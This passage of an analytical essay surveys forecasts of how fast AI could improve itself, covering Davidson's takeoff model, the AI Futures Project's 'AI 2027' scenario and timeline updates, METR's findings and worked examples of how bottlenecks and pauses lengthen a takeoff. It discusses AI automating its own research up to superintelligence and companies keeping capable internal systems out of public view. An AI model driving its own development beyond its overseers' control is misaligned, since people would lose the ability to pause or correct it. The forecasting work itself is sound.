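Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes other arguments on both sides. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a model of the loop and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies to such doubts with the example of mathematics, where AI went from unreliable addition in 2023 to a reported solution of a famous open problem in 2026. He thinks AI research also contains many easy discoveries that a persistent system could make. Many proofs are much easier to check than ideas about training, which weakens the comparison,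 but the example is still a good reason not to assume that the loop will strengthen gradually.

### What METR's findings would change

METR published its assessment of Anthropic after both calculations. It bears on three of their inputs.

Software efficiency is probably growing faster than the threefold rate that Cunningham and colleagues assumed, because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. If compute and software each used to account for half of the rise in Anthropic's index scores, software would now have to contribute three times as much for the total rise to double.

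Research effort has probably grown faster too, which pushes r the other way. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Also, dividing one growth rate by the other gives r only when progress is steady, and METR's main finding is that progress wasn't steady.

The response of research effort to capability, e, may have changed most. If AI's share of the acceleration has grown since late 2025, as METR thinks, e has recently been higher than its 9% average. Suppose uplift reached fourfold over the 16 points, but rose from twofold to fourfold in the last five. The average for those five points would be about 15%, right at the threshold.

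Uplift would have to keep doubling about every 4.5 points on Epoch AI's index to stay above the threshold. The Slack polls at Anthropic showed uplift doubling from one model to the next, but they are weak evidence, and it isn't clear how many points apart the two models would be.

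## How long a takeoff would last

Nobody knows yet whether the feedback loop can sustain itself, but several forecasters have estimated how long a takeoff would last under different assumptions. A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from one stated level of capability to a much higher one. Forecasters choose different levels, so two of them could expect the same future and still give different estimates.

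### From 20% to 100% of tasks

Tom Davidson developed the approach behind much of this work in a 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from using AI for the task and could make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority. There also have to be enough chips to run the number of copies of the AI needed for these tasks.

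The 20% figure is fairly arbitrary. Davidson thought a few one-off successes, such as automated driving, could account for 5%, and that AI might already have transformed the world by the time the figure reached 50%. At 20%, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy if companies used it wherever it was profitable.

Davidson estimates how long a takeoff would last by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train the second AI than the first. His best guess is 10,000 times as much, though he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. The evidence for these figures is thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cover the distance, which suggests a factor of roughly 100,000. The relationship between brain size and IQ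 in people suggests a factor of only about 100.

The speed depends on three things:

effective compute = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent.

Without any help from AI, Davidson expected effective compute in the largest training run to grow about fivefold a year at first. Growth would slow to about 2.5-fold once that run could no longer take a larger share of the world's chips. On average this is roughly a tenfold increase every two years, so a 10,000-fold increase takes eight years. He then made the calculation more realistic in several steps:

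| Version of the calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple estimate without AI help | 8 years |
| Detailed model with more bottlenecks, still without AI help | about 12 years |
| Detailed model with AI speeding up research and the economy | about 5 years |
| Median when the uncertain inputs vary | about 3 years |

AI's help more than halves the time, mostly because automation has a greater effect as it spreads. If AI does half the tasks in research, people can focus on the other half and get twice as much of it done. AI can also do far more of its own half than people did, which helps until the human half limits total output. In Davidson's version of the CES formula, automating a share x of the tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x) and at most the cube of that. Automating 20% therefore raises output 1.25-fold to 2-fold, and automating 75% raises it 4-fold to 64-fold.

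The median is lower than the best-guess result partly because AI research may be easier to automate than other work. In that case, AI would already be speeding up its own development when it reached the 20% mark. The range is wide, with a 10% chance of a takeoff shorter than about ten months and a 10% chance of one longer than 12.5 years. After adjusting for things the model leaves out, Davidson kept his median at three years but widened this range to between four months and 20 years.

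The model includes several of the main bottlenecks. Experiments need chips, ideas get harder to find, researchers duplicate each other's work, and new chip designs take time to reach production. Physical capital also limits the economy. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI workers with no extra machines or buildings would raise world output only about sixfold. He left out data, practice environments, and the delay between developing and deploying an AI system. He also assumed that AI improves smoothly as research effort grows, so the model can't represent a sudden breakthrough.

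### What has changed since 2023

Davidson's simulations gave a median date of 2043 for AI that can do all cognitive work. They assumed that investors would recognise AI's potential around 2034. Within months of the report, Astral Codex Ten called that date far too conservative. The simulations also assumed that AI software would double in efficiency every 2.5 years. By 2025, Forethought estimated that it was doubling about every six months.

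With newer data on compute and software, Davidson's model gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Takeoff should also be shorter. If effective compute grows about 11-fold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a 10,000-fold increase takes just under four years instead of eight. If spending stopped rising and only software and chip prices kept improving, the same increase would take about six years.

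These calculations keep Davidson's guess about the distance, and nobody has a much better one. Effective compute is also a less convincing measure of capability than it was in 2023, because companies now get large gains from reinforcement learning and other methods that a single scale describes poorly. The AI Futures Project still uses the measure in its model but admits that treating training compute as one number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

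### Coding first, then research taste

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over its own development. Its December 2025 model starts with current systems and follows the automation of AI research in three stages.

The first stage ends with an "automated coder", meaning that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. To estimate when this will happen, the forecasters extended METR's time-horizon trend and guessed the length of task an automated coder would have to complete. They then adjusted for AI's growing help with research and for slower growth in compute and staff.

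During the second stage, AI acquires research taste. An automated coder can prepare experiments quickly, but the company has a limited number of chips to run them on, so faster coding helps less and less. Progress then depends on getting more from each experiment. By August 2026, the forecasters thought the best human researchers get about four times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher at the same company. The stage ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", which has the taste of the best human researcher and makes human researchers unnecessary.

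In the third stage, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence. The forecasters define superintelligence as an AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice as far above the best people as the best people are above the median professional.

Whether the third stage takes months or years depends largely on whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. With median inputs, taste improves slightly too slowly. If AI's only further improvements were in taste, each doubling of the research speed-up would take 20% longer than the last, so four doublings would take 32 months if the first took six. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings get shorter. If each took 30% less time than the last, again starting from six months, four would take 15 months. Growth in the supply of chips speeds up both cases.

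Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, ran the model with his own inputs. It gave a 26% chance that the takeoff from an automated coder to superintelligence would last no more than a year, and a 43% chance that it would last no more than three. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and manufacturing chips, and because companies might switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

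With Lifland's inputs, the December model predicts a slightly stronger kind of automated coder about five years later than a similar version of the model behind *AI 2027*. The forecasters attribute about one year of this to including experiment compute, which the old model left out, and about another year to slower growth in compute and staff. Two more years come from expecting less help from early AI systems, partly because the old model did not account for diminishing returns. Other input changes add the remaining year. Small changes in how forecasters treat a bottleneck can therefore move a predicted date by more than a year, even before takeoff begins.

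### How the forecasts moved in 2026

In January, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), relaying The Guardian, reported that the *AI 2027* group had pushed its forecast for superintelligence back to 2034. The group's timelines then got shorter with each update. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median for an automated coder to a date more than a year earlier.

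| Forecast made | Milestone | Median or main forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo November 2027, Brendan Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the forecasters think it will probably arrive in 2027 |

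The original model relied heavily on time horizons. METR criticised this in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026). Changing one input, which sets whether longer horizons get easier to reach, could move the automated coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model predicts 99% automation of AI R&D in about 2032. METR doesn't use it to estimate how fast progress would be afterwards, because the model doesn't separate research taste from engineering.

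In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added two other ways to forecast when an automated coder would arrive. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would need an uplift of 20. The part above 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. His final median was November 2027 because the full model and other evidence pointed to earlier dates.

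They also corrected an omission that had made takeoff too fast. The earlier version let AI systems benefit from better software immediately, while the new one simulates the training run needed to apply it. Halstead separately capped some simulated takeoffs at ten, five or two years, because AI would eventually speed up chip production. He also gave a quarter of the simulations a minimum length of six months, in case real research has slow steps that the model leaves out.

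After METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the forecasters found that they had been too cautious. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive, had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi.

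The forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Simple extrapolations of research taste, reported uplift and Anthropic's automation levels put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Among simulations from the forecasters' main model in which AI's speed-up had reached 1.7 by November, the median date was February 2027. The date was later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

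February 2027 deserves the least confidence of these dates. It relies on a rare set of simulations from a model that had just failed a test for reasons the forecasters couldn't work out. The 1.7 figure also depends on METR being right to credit AI with about 80% of the acceleration. If extra chips for experiments caused most of it, as they could have, AI's contribution would be well below 1.7 and these forecasts would lose much of their support. The simpler extrapolations agree with one another fairly well, but several use data or staff surveys from the same company.

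Data on real work also gives reason for doubt. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time inside the company grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. Naam thinks benchmarks favour neat tasks that a computer can score, so forecasts that extend benchmark trends exaggerate what AI will soon be able to do. A superhuman AI researcher would have to finish long, messy tasks alone.

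Other people who follow AI closely are less sure about 2027. *Quickly, There's No Time*, another post on thezvi, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and says it would be surprising but not shocking if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even most people worried about AI takeover think such extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

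I think the new evidence justifies expecting faster progress than these forecasters did in January, but the dates moved so far in eleven months that I wouldn't put much confidence in a particular year. The forecasts assume that companies go as fast as they technically can, so pauses like OpenAI's would lengthen the timelines.

### The clocks start and stop at different points

The forecasts time different parts of the process:

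| Forecast | Clock starts | Clock stops | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, whole economy | AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could automate 100% | Median of 3 years |
| Davidson, AI software and chip research | AI could automate 20% of these tasks | AI could automate 100% | Median of 5 years |
| Davidson, last stage | AI matches professionals at all cognitive tasks | Superintelligence | Less than a year |
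| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 30% chance of under 1 year, 60% of under 3 |
| Forethought | AI fully automates AI R&D | "Dramatically more advanced" AI | Possibly months, if a software-only explosion happens |

Davidson estimates a longer takeoff for AI research than for the whole economy, even though he thinks research is easier to automate. AI would reach 20% of research tasks first, while progress was still fairly slow. By the time it could do 20% of tasks across the economy, it might already be doing most of the research, so the economy-wide takeoff would be measured from a point when progress was fast. Forecasters can therefore make a takeoff look shorter by choosing a later starting point.

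Lifland's forecast covers a period that starts only when AI can replace a company's programmers, so it leaves out much of the time when AI does part of the research. That period also ends later than the one in Davidson's main estimate. Comparing the two would require knowing what share of research tasks an automated coder could do, and neither forecast includes that figure.

Forethought starts counting later than Lifland, when AI can do all of AI R&D and not only the coding. Its estimate depends on the returns to research, r, being high enough for software progress to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance of an explosion in which effective compute increases 100,000-fold within a single year. That is about 17 doublings, which would take more than eight years of software progress at one doubling every six months. The increase is also ten times the gap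 between Davidson's 20% and 100% marks. Retraining would delay such an explosion, so progress might be much slower in the first few months after full automation.

A simple model by Davidson, which Lifland and colleagues used in November, predicts superintelligence in about a year, again only if software alone can sustain an explosion. This is compatible with Forethought's estimate of "months" because the year starts in late 2026, before AI has fully automated AI research, and so covers more of the process.

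### A worked timeline

Suppose AI has to make as much progress as would take ten years at the old pace. If AI doubles the pace but never raises it further, this takes five years. If AI instead speeds up progress by a factor of 2 in the first year, 4 in the second and 8 after that, it takes 2.5 years. The first two years bring six years' worth of progress, and the remaining four years' worth takes six months.

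Suppose a shortage of chips for experiments stops the speed-up from going above 4. The last four years' worth of progress then takes a year instead of six months, so the total is three years. The bottleneck halves the final pace but adds only six months to the total. The table shows what happens if the distance is longer or the acceleration starts later.

| Speed-up | Time for 10 years' worth of progress | Time for 30 years' worth |
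|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 5 years | 15 years |
| 2, then 4, then 8 | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 2, then never more than 4 | 3 years | 8 years |
| 2 for two years, 4 for one, then 8 | 3.25 years | 5.75 years |

The extra time caused by a cap is

remaining progress × (1/capped speed − 1/uncapped speed).

For ten years' worth of progress, a cap at 4 adds 4 × (1/4 − 1/8), or half a year. Even if the uncapped speed were infinite, the cap would add only one year. A cap at 2 would add 2.5 years compared with the second row, because it affects more of the progress and slows that part more. For 30 years' worth of progress, a cap at 4 adds three years.

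A bottleneck adds years if it keeps the pace low or if the takeoff requires a lot of progress. Scarce experiment compute, or people who have to approve every decision, could cap the pace. The cap may rise during the takeoff as a company buys more chips or trusts AI with more decisions, in which case it adds less time than the table suggests.

An obstacle that delays the acceleration adds about the same amount of time whatever the distance. In the last row, AI takes an extra year to improve from a speed-up of 2 to 4. This adds nine months to both journeys rather than a full year, because the company still makes progress during the extra year. That progress would have taken two years at the old pace, and would otherwise have been made in three months at eight times the old pace. A delay in acquiring research taste could have this effect.

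A complete halt, such as a safety pause, delays a takeoff by its full length, whatever the speed-up. At a speed-up of 8, a six-month halt holds up progress that would take four years at the normal pace. Training runs are like a series of short halts if the company can't make much progress while it waits. Five generations of AI that each need two months of training and testing would take ten months, even if the research in between were instant. That would be a minor delay in a ten-year takeoff but would rule out a six-month one.

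### What AI could do and what the economy does

All of these forecasts measure takeoff by what AI could do. Davidson considered measuring it by economic growth instead, for example by how long growth takes to rise from 5% a year to 30%, but AI might improve explosively while other bottlenecks delayed most of its effect on output. His definition also gives organisations up to a year to adopt AI for each task and assumes they make it a priority. Many won't, so AI could pass both his 20% and 100% marks before most workplaces had changed much.

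The gap between the two kinds of takeoff could be long. If American businesses keep adopting AI at the recent rate of half a percentage point a month, only about 30% of them will be using it at all by the end of 2027, even if AI can do all white-collar work by then. AI that capable would surely spread faster, but contracts, liability and the shortage of robots would still slow it down. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, said in January that the "enormous inertia" of the real world would delay complete social change.

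During such a gap, growth and employment could look almost normal while a few companies had AI systems better than any human expert. Governments that relied on economic statistics for warning would get it late. Some AIs, such as those that could break into computer systems or design weapons, would be dangerous even if only one company had them.

AI companies might make the gap longer. A company that expected its next model to be far more valuable would have reason to use more of its chips for research and serve fewer customers now. Anyone judging by its products would then underestimate its internal systems, as already happens to some extent with Anthropic's public models.

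Revenue might be the earliest public sign of a widening gap. The AI Futures Project finds that the leading AI company's annualised revenue has so far grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If scores kept rising but revenue fell well behind that trend, it would mean either that customers were slow to find uses for the new abilities or that the companies were keeping more of their chips for themselves.
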